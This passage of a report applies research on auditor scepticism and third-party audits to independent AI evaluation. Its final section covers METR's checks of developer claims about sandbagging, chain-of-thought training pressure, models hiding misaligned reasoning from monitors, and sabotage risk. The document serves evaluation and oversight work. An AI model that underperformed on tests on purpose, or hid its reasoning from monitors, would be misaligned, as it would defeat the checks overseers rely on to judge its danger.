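*Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* (Nolder, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis, 2022) tested whether the language of a firm's guidance could make auditors more sceptical. Fifty-eight experienced auditors from three of the four largest firms judged an estimate by a fictional German electronics manufacturer, received guidance on how to check it, and then judged it again. Half received guidance that included words such as "receptive", "open", "alert", "objective" and "unbiased". The other half received guidance in the usual vocabulary of auditing standards, such as "test", "review" and "determine".

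Auditors who read the sceptical version came up with more valid arguments for and against the estimate. By the researchers' standard, they were better at judging whether it was reasonable, and they agreed more with one another. They also stayed concerned about a misstatement, whereas the conventional guidance made auditors less concerned. Words like "open" and "objective" encourage neutrality more than suspicion, which may be why auditors who read the sceptical version thought of more arguments on both sides.

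The two groups did not differ significantly in how much further testing they recommended. That is disappointing, because inspectors often fault auditors for testing estimates too little. It is also a little puzzling, because the sceptical wording had kept concern high, and concern was the main predictor of how much testing an auditor recommended. The result may be due to chance, since with about 29 auditors in each group, the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

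Wording that emphasizes one source of error can also draw attention away from another. A figure may be wrong because managers skewed it or because nobody can measure the quantity precisely. Van Landuyt (2021) tested the effect of emphasizing each cause in *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors’ sensitivity to measurement imprecision?* In three studies, the last with professional auditors, emphasizing only managers' bias made participants neglect imprecision, but emphasizing only imprecision did not make them neglect bias.

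The figures AI evaluators review can be very imprecise, as METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A reviewer who has just read a warning about developers' commercial motives might overlook this imprecision and spend a week looking for signs of manipulation in a number that is mostly noise.

### Training evaluators, or choosing sceptical ones

There is little direct evidence on teaching auditors about anchoring, because Henrizi and colleagues only compared auditors who already knew about such biases with those who didn't. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is a better test of training, though with students. Business students played a computer game that taught them about biases. They also worked on a case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, about whether a racing team should compete. Students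 who played the game before doing the case were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, racing, than those who played it afterwards. The evidence seemed to support racing only if students didn't look for evidence against it. Because caution was the right choice in this case, the training could have made students more cautious without making them better judges.

A firm could also try to hire sceptical people. Scepticism is usually measured with a 30-item questionnaire that Hurtt published in 2010. It covers six traits, three of which concern evidence: a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgement, and a desire for knowledge. The others are autonomy, self-esteem and an understanding of other people.

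Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, gave the questionnaire to 253 experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany, who also judged whether a company could stay in business. The researchers varied the order of the evidence to measure recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last. When auditors updated their judgement after each item, those who scored higher on the three evidence traits showed less recency bias. When auditors saw all the evidence before making a judgement in a complex task, those with higher overall scores put in more effort, which reduced the bias.

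This supports the questionnaire, but the earlier studies that Koch and colleagues review were inconclusive. In one, trait scepticism improved students' performance but not auditors'. In another, it had no effect on how auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Koch and colleagues suspect that a fraud case makes everyone sceptical and so hides differences in character. If they are right, personality matters most in routine work. But nobody in their experiments had to resist a figure from management, so the results are little evidence of whether sceptical people anchor less on a client's number.

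### Having to justify a judgement

In these experiments, accountability means that people expect to have to explain their judgement to someone. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, predicted that it would reduce biases that come from too little effort, because it makes people try harder, but not biases that come from the information itself, because it doesn't change what people know or remember.

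Kennedy's two examples were recency, a bias due to low effort, and the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know how something turned out can't set that knowledge aside when they judge what others could have foreseen. The predictions largely held. Accountability eliminated recency among MBA students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or auditors.

Kennedy found that professional auditors showed no recency bias to begin with, and guessed that they carried the habit of accountability over from work. That guess now looks doubtful, since Koch and colleagues found recency bias in experienced auditors. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, also found it among junior audit staff, and removed it simply by having them review the matter themselves, which costs much less than an outside panel.

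If anchoring on a developer's figure resembles the curse of knowledge, safety evaluators can't undo it by trying harder, and the only sure protection is not to see the figure too early. Some of the psychological evidence points that way, since neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy made a reliable difference in the experiments that varied them directly. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that accountability is a poor substitute for an independent estimate.

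More realistic experiments show that accountability can easily fail in practice. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, nine suggesting mismanagement and nine suggesting the opposite, and judged how likely mismanagement was. They couldn't take notes or look back. In the first two experiments, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, some participants were told that someone would assess their judgements. Many apparently missed or ignored this, and it had no effect. The order of the evidence did affect the judgements, slightly more among the professionals.

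In a third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some participants were told they would have to explain their judgements face to face to colleagues and professors at the same workshop. They remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, though they didn't combine the arguments any better. The study reports that accountability also guarded against recency bias. The case had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether accountability made the judgements more accurate. An evaluator would probably respond much more to a scheduled meeting with critical colleagues than to a contract clause about possible review.

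Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) did measure accuracy, in two experiments where people learned to make numerical judgements from several cues. Having to justify their judgements made participants less confident but no more accurate, and it did not change how they reached their answers. Lower confidence might still lead a reviewer to ask for another test, but it is not a sign of better judgement.

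### Rewarding doubts that find nothing

Changing who pays the auditor would be a more drastic reform, and the evidence on it comes from field research. Most experiments on incentives have been about how supervisors treat their auditors. Following up a justified doubt often takes extra hours, annoys the client and turns up no error, which researchers call "costly scepticism".

*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) confirmed an earlier finding that supervisors tend to reward audit staff whose appropriate doubts uncover a misstatement but mark down staff whose equally appropriate doubts don't. It also tested recording in the budget file that the extra hours were due to scepticism, so that supervisors would not blame the auditor for them. This didn't help in any of three studies. If one suspicious sign in ten reflects a real error, an auditor who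 always follows up will be marked down nine times out of ten for doing the right thing.

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer) tested the effect of rewarding such doubts on 112 audit seniors. The auditors read that they had recently questioned a company's depreciation figures, gone over budget, upset the client and found nothing wrong. Half read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations", and half that the rating was "Met Expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward.

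All of them then checked sales at another part of the company. Sales had risen by 9%, but measures such as customer and employee numbers had fallen, which is a warning sign. They had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version of the file.

Among auditors without the reward, 35% wanted more work done when the warning sign was minor and 70% when it was severe. Among those with the reward, the share was about the same in both cases, and only 44% wanted more work when the sign was severe. The auditors also listed the issues they would raise with their manager. Without the reward, 31% would have mentioned a minor warning sign and 79% a severe one. With the reward, the shares were 44% and 53%.

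NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), a press release, says that the rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags. But in the working paper, the two groups wanted more audit work about equally often overall. The reward mainly stopped auditors from matching their response to the evidence. Counting mentions of a severe sign as hits and mentions of a minor one as false alarms gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 without the reward and 0.2 with it. These figures are rough because only about 18 auditors saw each version.

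In Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's explanation, auditors see a reward for fruitless doubts as lucky, because they know supervisors rarely give one. The reward also moves them up the ranking against colleagues, which decides raises and promotions. Another investigation would probably find nothing and wouldn't earn a second reward, so it could only lower their ranking, and they avoid it.

Several results fit this account. The rewarded auditors saw that the severe sign was inconsistent with the sales figure, but many chose not to act on it. They also expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they rated it themselves. In a second experiment, 36 professional auditors responded to the reward much as before, but 52 graduate students, who hadn't yet learned to find such a reward surprising, became more likely to follow up warning signs.

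Making the reward predictable may reduce the bias. In a third experiment, with 71 accounting students, those who read that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism found and investigated more warning signs. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that consistent rewards also worked on practising auditors following up warnings from data analysis software. But the rewards made no difference when most of the warnings were likely to be false, and auditors were less sceptical in that case to begin with. Their lower scepticism could be sensible, because investigating warnings that are nearly always wrong is a poor use of time. An organisation that checks AI transcripts with an automated monitor would do well to reduce false alarms before rewarding people for investigating the monitor's warnings.

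Whether supervisors consistently support scepticism depends on their own bosses. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 auditors, most of whom had experience evaluating staff. Those who expected their bosses to approve of costly scepticism gave higher ratings to a subordinate who had shown it, as did those who were used to consulting their supervisors about their own doubts.

A successful objection can also make auditors more lenient afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) found that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its controls than after reporting none. The paper attributes this to "licensing", in which people who have just done the right thing feel free to be lenient. Luippold's decoy errors seem to have had the opposite effect. Perhaps finding a fault makes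 auditors more suspicious, but reporting one makes them less willing to argue with the client again.

### Which remedies researchers have tested for false alarms

None of these experiments seems to have given auditors a mix of sound and misstated accounts and counted how often they wrongly objected with and without the remedy, though some come closer to this than others.

The recency experiments are fairly informative, because an auditor who had only become more suspicious would judge the company more harshly in both orders of evidence, and the gap between the orders would remain. Self-review closed that gap, as did accountability among students, so both did more than make people suspicious. The experiment with car experts used anchors that were too high and too low, which rules out a general shift in one direction as the explanation. But neither result shows that auditors using these methods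 would still accept a client's figure when it is correct. The experiment on rewards did vary how much doubt the evidence deserved, and it revealed a problem that the overall averages had hidden.

Researchers tested documenting contrary evidence, sceptical wording and withholding the client's figure on single estimates that they expected good auditors to question, so the results can't show how these methods would affect judgements of a sound estimate. Kinney and Uecker's question leads to more false alarms by design, which is acceptable where a missed problem is much worse than wasted work.

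Nobody seems to have tried any of these remedies on AI evaluators, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Intervention | How it is meant to work | Best evidence | Main weakness | Nearest equivalent in an AI assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the client's figure | Keeps the auditor's estimate independent | Pike and colleagues: 54% found the cause of an error, against 13% | Every file contained an error | Write down expected scores before reading the system card |
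| Sequential unmasking | Fixes the reading of ambiguous evidence before the comparison | Dror and Hampikian: 1 of 17 analysts without case details agreed with the original conclusion | Shows the need for it, not its effect | Score the evaluator's own runs before seeing the developer's |
| Asking for the chance of exceeding a limit | Makes anchoring err towards caution | Kinney and Uecker: audit seniors judging samples | Leads to unnecessary testing | Ask how likely the model is to exceed the danger threshold |
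| Listing weaknesses first | Brings known faults to mind before a good result does | Glover and colleagues: auditors rated a weak test 3.3, against 4.1 | No effect on students; no strong test for comparison | List a test's faults before learning the score |
| Considering the opposite | Brings contrary reasons to mind | Mussweiler and colleagues: car experts moved less towards the anchor | May also push people away from correct figures | Ask whether the test would seem as good if the model had failed it |
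| Documenting contrary evidence | Changes how auditors interpret what they find | Austin and colleagues: 114 senior auditors | Tested only on a biased estimate | Require a section on evidence against the report's conclusion |
| Sceptical wording | Encourages an open, alert way of thinking | Nolder and colleagues: 58 auditors gave more valid arguments | No detectable change in recommended testing | Rewrite the evaluation guide |
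| Bias training | Teaches people to notice their own errors | Sellier and colleagues: students made a bad choice 29% less often | Caution was always the right answer | Train staff on past evaluation mistakes |
| Choosing sceptical people | Selects for careful use of evidence | Koch and colleagues: less recency bias among 253 auditors | Earlier studies were inconclusive | Use the questionnaire in hiring |
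| Accountability or self-review | Increases effort | Ashton and Kennedy: self-review removed recency bias | May not help with anchoring | Defend the draft in front of critical colleagues |
| Consistent rewards for costly scepticism | Makes fruitless but justified doubts safe for a career | Barr-Pulliam and colleagues: practising auditors became more sceptical | Fails when most warnings are false; one-off rewards can backfire | Give credit for well-reasoned checks that find nothing |

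## Field trials, interviews and archival records of auditors at work

The auditors in these experiments judged invented companies and did not face the fees, deadlines and inspectors of real audits, or the risk that a client would replace them for giving an unwelcome answer. Researchers have studied auditors under these pressures through a large field trial, interviews and archival records, but this evidence rarely shows what the auditor should have concluded. A trial with polluting factories in India did show this, because someone else could measure the pollution again.

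### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the state regulator. The rules contain safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so probably many auditors skipped some samples.

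Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

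- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

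Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives the shares of readings that their estimates imply.

| | Old system: auditors' reports | Old system: measured again | New system: auditors' reports | New system: measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
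| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit), all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just within it, dust from boiler chimneys | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors' reports overstated the compliance rate by 29 percentage points. The new system cut that to about five points.

### What the auditors were doing

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. A reading just under the limit is convenient for a factory because it meets the standard without looking suspiciously good. The difference rules out two innocent explanations that Duflo and colleagues considered, that factories might clean up just enough to comply or that the regulator might have set the limit where most factories already were, since either would have produced the same cluster in the colleges'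 readings. For dust, the colleges found 59% of readings above the limit, while auditors reported 7%.

Anchoring doesn't explain the pattern well either. Readings anchored to a familiar number would cluster on both sides of it, but these auditors reported very few readings above the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up data. An auditor who never takes a sample has no evidence to doubt, so the trial measured honesty and effort more than scepticism.

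The 29 points are also a net figure, equal to false reports of compliance minus false reports of violations. The gap would also have narrowed if auditors had just become more willing to report violations everywhere. That seems unlikely, because the comparison comes from the second year, when auditors risked a lower fee if they exaggerated pollution.

The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors joining the new system. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new one. The same firms were evidently more honest under the new system, which fits Nolder and Kadous's view that scepticism depends more on the situation than on character.

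About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the least likely to file. Reweighting the data to allow for this reduced the estimated effect on false reports from 23 percentage points to 19. After reweighting, the estimate of how much the new system narrowed the average gap between auditors' pollution readings and the colleges' was too uncertain to rely on.

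### Whether the factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Factories under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely high readings at factories under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped extreme readings.

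The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. These factories may have cut pollution most because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

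*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the trial's funder, gives a preliminary analysis of the trial's second arm. In that arm, the regulator's retired staff roughly doubled official inspections at some factories, from two a year to four. Those factories received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from punishment. Given the uncertainty, the two arms' effects on pollution are too close to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

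If the result carries over to AI, more accurate evaluations would change a developer's behaviour mainly where someone acts on a bad one.

### Why the trial can't separate the parts

Every factory in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment can't show which part worked. Testing the parts in every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few per group for useful estimates. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. Auditors could keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the client, if nobody checked their readings. Checks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors at random would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

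Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would, on average, have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to make up numbers. The threat of exposure, or of losing later work, must therefore have mattered too.

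The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, so there is some evidence on whether it had an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling from season to season, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus had a separate effect, and they may be right. But the researchers had also just reassigned auditors to factories, more audit firms had joined, and auditors had learned how their first-year readings scored. That feedback alone might have made some of them more careful.

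The evidence on checks is weaker still. Auditors had no reason to expect checks at factories under the old system, and those who had recently had a reading checked at one reported more accurately at such factories afterwards. A recent check made no difference under the new system, where auditors already knew that checks were likely.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and the colleges checking them might eventually have begun to collude.

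### Checking management's model instead of building another

Auditing standards give financial auditors three ways to audit an estimate, such as the value of a business a company has bought. They can test how managers arrived at it, make their own estimate, or check it against later events. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they choose. The auditors overwhelmingly tested management's estimate, one piece at a time.

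Checking an estimate piece by piece can fail even if every piece is defensible. Suppose a business's value equals its yearly cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Reasonable ranges might be $9 million to $11 million for cash flow, 8% to 10% for the discount rate and 1% to 3% for growth. The middle of each range gives a value of about $143 million, while the most favourable end of each gives $220 million. An auditor who checks each input separately will accept all three favourable figures, and may not notice that together they raise the value by more than 50%. A developer's risk report could similarly pass a claim-by-claim review but understate the overall risk, if each of its assumptions is a little optimistic.

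Auditors said they had missed inconsistencies between an estimate and either the company's other data or conditions outside the company. They said they had also relied too heavily on valuation specialists to find and challenge the most important assumptions.

Griffith and colleagues blame two conventions. Standards and firms' policies emphasise verifying management's model, and firms divide the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. They argue that firms took methods that work for accounts with little uncertainty, such as matching a payment to an invoice, and applied them to estimates for which they work less well. Inspections reinforce the habit, and so does firms' reluctance to change without a clearly better method. On this account, even auditors who sincerely want to be sceptical end up just checking management's inputs.

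The interviews show what auditors say they do, and 24 people are too few to establish how common each problem is. The interviews also don't show that auditors who build their own estimates catch more errors. Testing management's model may often be sensible, since managers know their business better and a second estimate takes time. In the experiment by Pike and colleagues, the auditors who made an estimate without the client's figure were no closer to the truth on average, although more of them found the error. In the follow-up by Fitzgerald and colleagues, an early estimate did not seem to protect auditors against persuasion by management. But the interviews suggest that the remedy in Pike and colleagues' experiment may be rare in practice because auditors are free to make an independent estimate and mostly choose not to.

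*How Valuation Specialists Influence Fair Value Measurements* reports interviews with valuation specialists at audit firms, who sometimes value assets for a company's managers and sometimes check such valuations for auditors. The interviews indicate that specialists use the leeway in these estimates to support the figures managers prefer and to avoid large disagreements. An auditor who gives a specialist the difficult part of an estimate may therefore get an answer slanted towards the managers' figure.

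Some of the same researchers also tested a way to change how auditors think. In an experiment reported in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) put auditors in a "deliberative" mindset, in which people weigh up a question before settling on an answer. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates. Narrow thinking therefore seems to be part of the problem, and a prompt can reduce it, at least for a while. It is unclear whether the prompt would still work during a busy season at a firm whose forms cover only management's inputs.

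### Risky clients in safe offices

Anchoring is hard to study in archives because nobody records what an auditor would have thought without the anchor. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk*, a 2016 conference paper, uses the other clients of the same audit office as the benchmark. With clients' actual risk held constant, auditors were more cautious towards a client that looked risky beside the office's other clients, acting more conservatively and charging higher fees. Such clients were also more likely to change auditors the next year.

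The paper calls this anchoring, but the effect is the opposite of the one in the experiments. Suppose an office's usual clients have a risk of 2 out of 10 and a new client has a risk of 5. If auditors anchored on the usual level, as they did on the client's figure in the laboratory, they would treat the new client as perhaps a 4. Judging by the records, they treat it as more like a 6, which psychologists call a contrast effect. An AI evaluator who had just tested several alarming models might underrate the danger of the next one by contrast, or overrate it through anchoring.

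The result may have an explanation other than bias. Researchers can control only for the risks they can measure, and the auditors may have known about others. An office with mostly safe clients may also lack experience with risky ones and need extra hours to audit them properly. And a higher fee may cover the cost of a possible lawsuit rather than reflect scepticism.

### What inspectors and enforcers find

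Regulators judge scepticism more directly, by reading the files of finished audits. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), told heads of audit in its letter *Challenge of Management* (2020) that inspections continued to find auditors struggling to challenge managers. The problem was worst in areas of the accounts that depend on judgement, such as long-term contracts, goodwill and the valuation of financial instruments. The auditors Griffith and colleagues interviewed had described similar difficulties.

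That agreement is some reassurance that the experiments identified a real problem, but inspection findings can't show how large it is. Inspectors see what auditors wrote down, so a fierce argument in a meeting may go unrecorded, while a firm that documents routine questions well may look more sceptical than it is. Regulators also tend to inspect riskier audits, which makes the average audit look worse than it is. And a finding of weak challenge doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, because an auditor can accept a correct figure for poor reasons.

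Enforcement cases, in which a regulator punishes an auditor, often cite a lack of scepticism. They are even harder to interpret, because most begin after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 60% of the auditors in such cases had failed to question managers' explanations. If 50% of auditors whose clients' accounts were sound had failed in the same way, the failing would barely distinguish the two groups. Enforcement records contain no such comparison. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning sign that looks obvious to them may have been one of many oddities in the file at the time. Kennedy's experiments found that people can't easily set aside knowledge of an outcome, even when they have to justify their judgement.

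If Griffith and colleagues are right, inspections also contribute to the problem that inspectors record, because an inspector who asks for evidence behind every input gives auditors a reason to spend their time on inputs.

### Who finds violations in supply chains

Many brands hire outside firms to check that their suppliers' factories don't use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. These "social auditors" can miss a lot. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that had locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met a respected labour standard.

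*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It counts the violations in each audit, an average of 6.5, including only types that auditors were supposed to judge the same way everywhere. It compares audits of the same factory with one another.

| Difference between audits | Difference in reported violations |
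|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Almost 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less.

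Unlike the Gujarat trial, these records contain no second measurement. A team that reports more violations may be more observant, or may count trivial faults that others sensibly ignore. Short and colleagues take higher counts as a sign of better audits. This is plausible when the violations include blocked exits, but they can't check this assumption.

The audit firm did not assign auditors at random. It said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes deliberate matching of auditors to factories less likely. Buyers usually decided who would pay for an audit. In interviews, the researchers found no sign that this decision depended on a supplier's record, but a buyer might still have shifted the bill to a supplier as its factory improved. If so, comparing audits by who paid would exaggerate the effect of payment. Factories do tend to improve, and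 auditors reported about 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The researchers allowed for this trend before estimating the effect of returning auditors.

Short and colleagues offer two explanations for that effect. Returning auditors may look for the problems they already know about and miss new ones, or they may have become too friendly with the managers. The records don't show which explanation is right. An evaluator who returns to the same AI developer for every new model could develop both problems.

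### Incentives or habits of thought

Field and laboratory results on incentives seem to conflict. In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors eliminated most false reports. In psychology experiments that varied payment directly, paying people for accuracy had little or no effect on anchoring.

The two results concern different kinds of error. An auditor in Gujarat could get the right answer by taking a sample and reporting the result, but the old system gave them a good reason not to. Someone whose estimate has drifted towards an anchor usually doesn't know it, so it isn't obvious what they could do differently to earn a bonus. Incentives should therefore matter most where evaluators can find out the truth but would rather not, and habits of thought should matter most where evaluators are already trying to find it.

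The form of the incentive matters too. In experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, unexpectedly rewarding auditors for doubts that turned up no problem made them less responsive to warning signs. The bonus in Gujarat followed a published formula and rewarded readings that matched an independent measurement, so no supervisor had to judge whether an auditor had been sceptical enough. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues likewise found that consistent rewards worked, at least when warnings were usually worth following up.

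The supply-chain records are the only ones here that allow a rough comparison of incentives and skills in the same audits. Who paid was associated with about as large a difference as four extra training courses, so money was hardly the dominant influence. The courses taught skills such as detecting altered payroll records, so their benefit may come more from knowledge than from scepticism. The effect of payment also looks small compared with the one in Gujarat, perhaps because buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, whereas in Gujarat the factories chose the auditor and controlled the fee.

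Field and laboratory studies also differ on the effect of experience. Payne and Ramsay found junior auditors more sceptical than senior ones, while experienced teams in the supply-chain records reported more violations. Both findings may hold, because Payne and Ramsay measured how truthful auditors thought a client was, and an experienced auditor may trust people more but still know better where to look. The field evidence is also mixed, as Short and colleagues cite studies in which government inspectors became less strict with experience.

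The field evidence is stronger for changing auditors' incentives than for changing how they think, because the Gujarat trial assigned factories at random and had correct answers to compare with the auditors' reports. But nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of changes in how auditors think, so the lack of field evidence doesn't show that those changes have little effect. The interviews also point to a cause other than greed or careless thinking. Auditors do the work that standards, forms and inspectors require, and most of those requirements concern management's numbers.

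What works for AI evaluators probably depends largely on the kind of claim they are checking. A second team can rerun a sample of hacking tests, much as the colleges remeasured the dust, so evaluators could be paid for accuracy or deterred by the threat of exposure. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is closer to valuing goodwill. No later measurement settles the question, so a pay scheme cannot reward accuracy, and the order in which evaluators work and the questions they have to answer are likely to matter more.

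## What evaluators found when they checked AI developers' claims

Published assessments of AI models are the nearest equivalent to a financial auditor's files. The most useful ones record what the developer claimed, what the evaluator asked about it, and what changed as a result. METR has published an unusually detailed series, mostly about Anthropic and OpenAI, so the published evidence mainly describes how one evaluator worked with two companies that agreed to cooperate.

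These cases show that some claims were wrong and how the mistakes were found, but not how many other mistakes went undetected. In Gujarat, engineers could measure a chimney's dust again and count the false readings. Nobody can look up how dangerous a model really was, and nobody planted errors in the developers' reports to see how many METR would catch.

### The assurance checklist

A test of a model's abilities means little if the model is holding back or if its training has made its behaviour misleading, and often only the developer would know. So when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its analysis. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

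METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. This second check wasn't fully independent, because reasoning reveals a model's intentions only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out, and METR had to rely largely on OpenAI for assurance that this was true of GPT-5.

METR's public report on GPT-5 left out the checklist's exact wording, as Sato, a METR employee, explained in an online comment. But METR printed a similar list, which it gave to Anthropic soon afterwards, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each of ten assumptions, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. Among them were these:

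- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability covered by its safety thresholds.
- It had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception, cheating or similar behaviour in its chain of thought.
- It had not seen any version of the model do badly on a test on purpose, and had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access and information were good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
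- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

METR could partly check the fourth assumption by working hard to get good results from the model. It had no comparable way to check the third, which also covers versions it never tested, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers so that people who knew the facts would have a chance to notice a false one.

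Several of the assumptions concern only what the developer knows. A company can truthfully confirm that it has "no known reason" to distrust its model's reasoning if nobody there has looked. Suppose an assumption has a 20% chance of being false. The developer confirms true assumptions 95% of the time and false ones 50% of the time, because the person answering hasn't heard of the problem. A confirmation then lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to about 12%. If follow-up questions halve the rate of mistaken confirmations, the chance falls to about 6% when the developer still confirms the assumption after answering them.

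For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published its key assumptions alongside a summary of what OpenAI had asserted about each. Readers can therefore work out which conclusions would be in doubt if OpenAI were wrong, although publishing the assertions doesn't make them more reliable.

### An answer that didn't survive a follow-up

Anthropic's pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. On the checklist, Anthropic initially indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but keep cheating.

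When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR ran no test of its own to uncover this. The first answer apparently came from miscommunication inside the company, so an evaluator looking for signs of dishonesty might have found none.

The correction affected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR only "mostly" agreed with that claim. It thought the model could have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, especially after this kind of pressure.

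METR's other attempts to verify answers made less progress. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, a good design because their accounts would be independent of those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. If half of the relevant staff would have known about a given problem, the chance of missing it would be 50% with one interview and about 6% with four.

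METR also could not verify some of its most important evidence, Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", and had to take them on trust. Effective compute measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic used the estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR considered these estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 to be the only information that mattered to its assessment but was missing from the public report.

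METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own collection of misbehaving AI transcripts. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the transcripts didn't match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. That seems a sensible reason, but the decision left METR relying on Anthropic's evidence of how accurate the monitors were.

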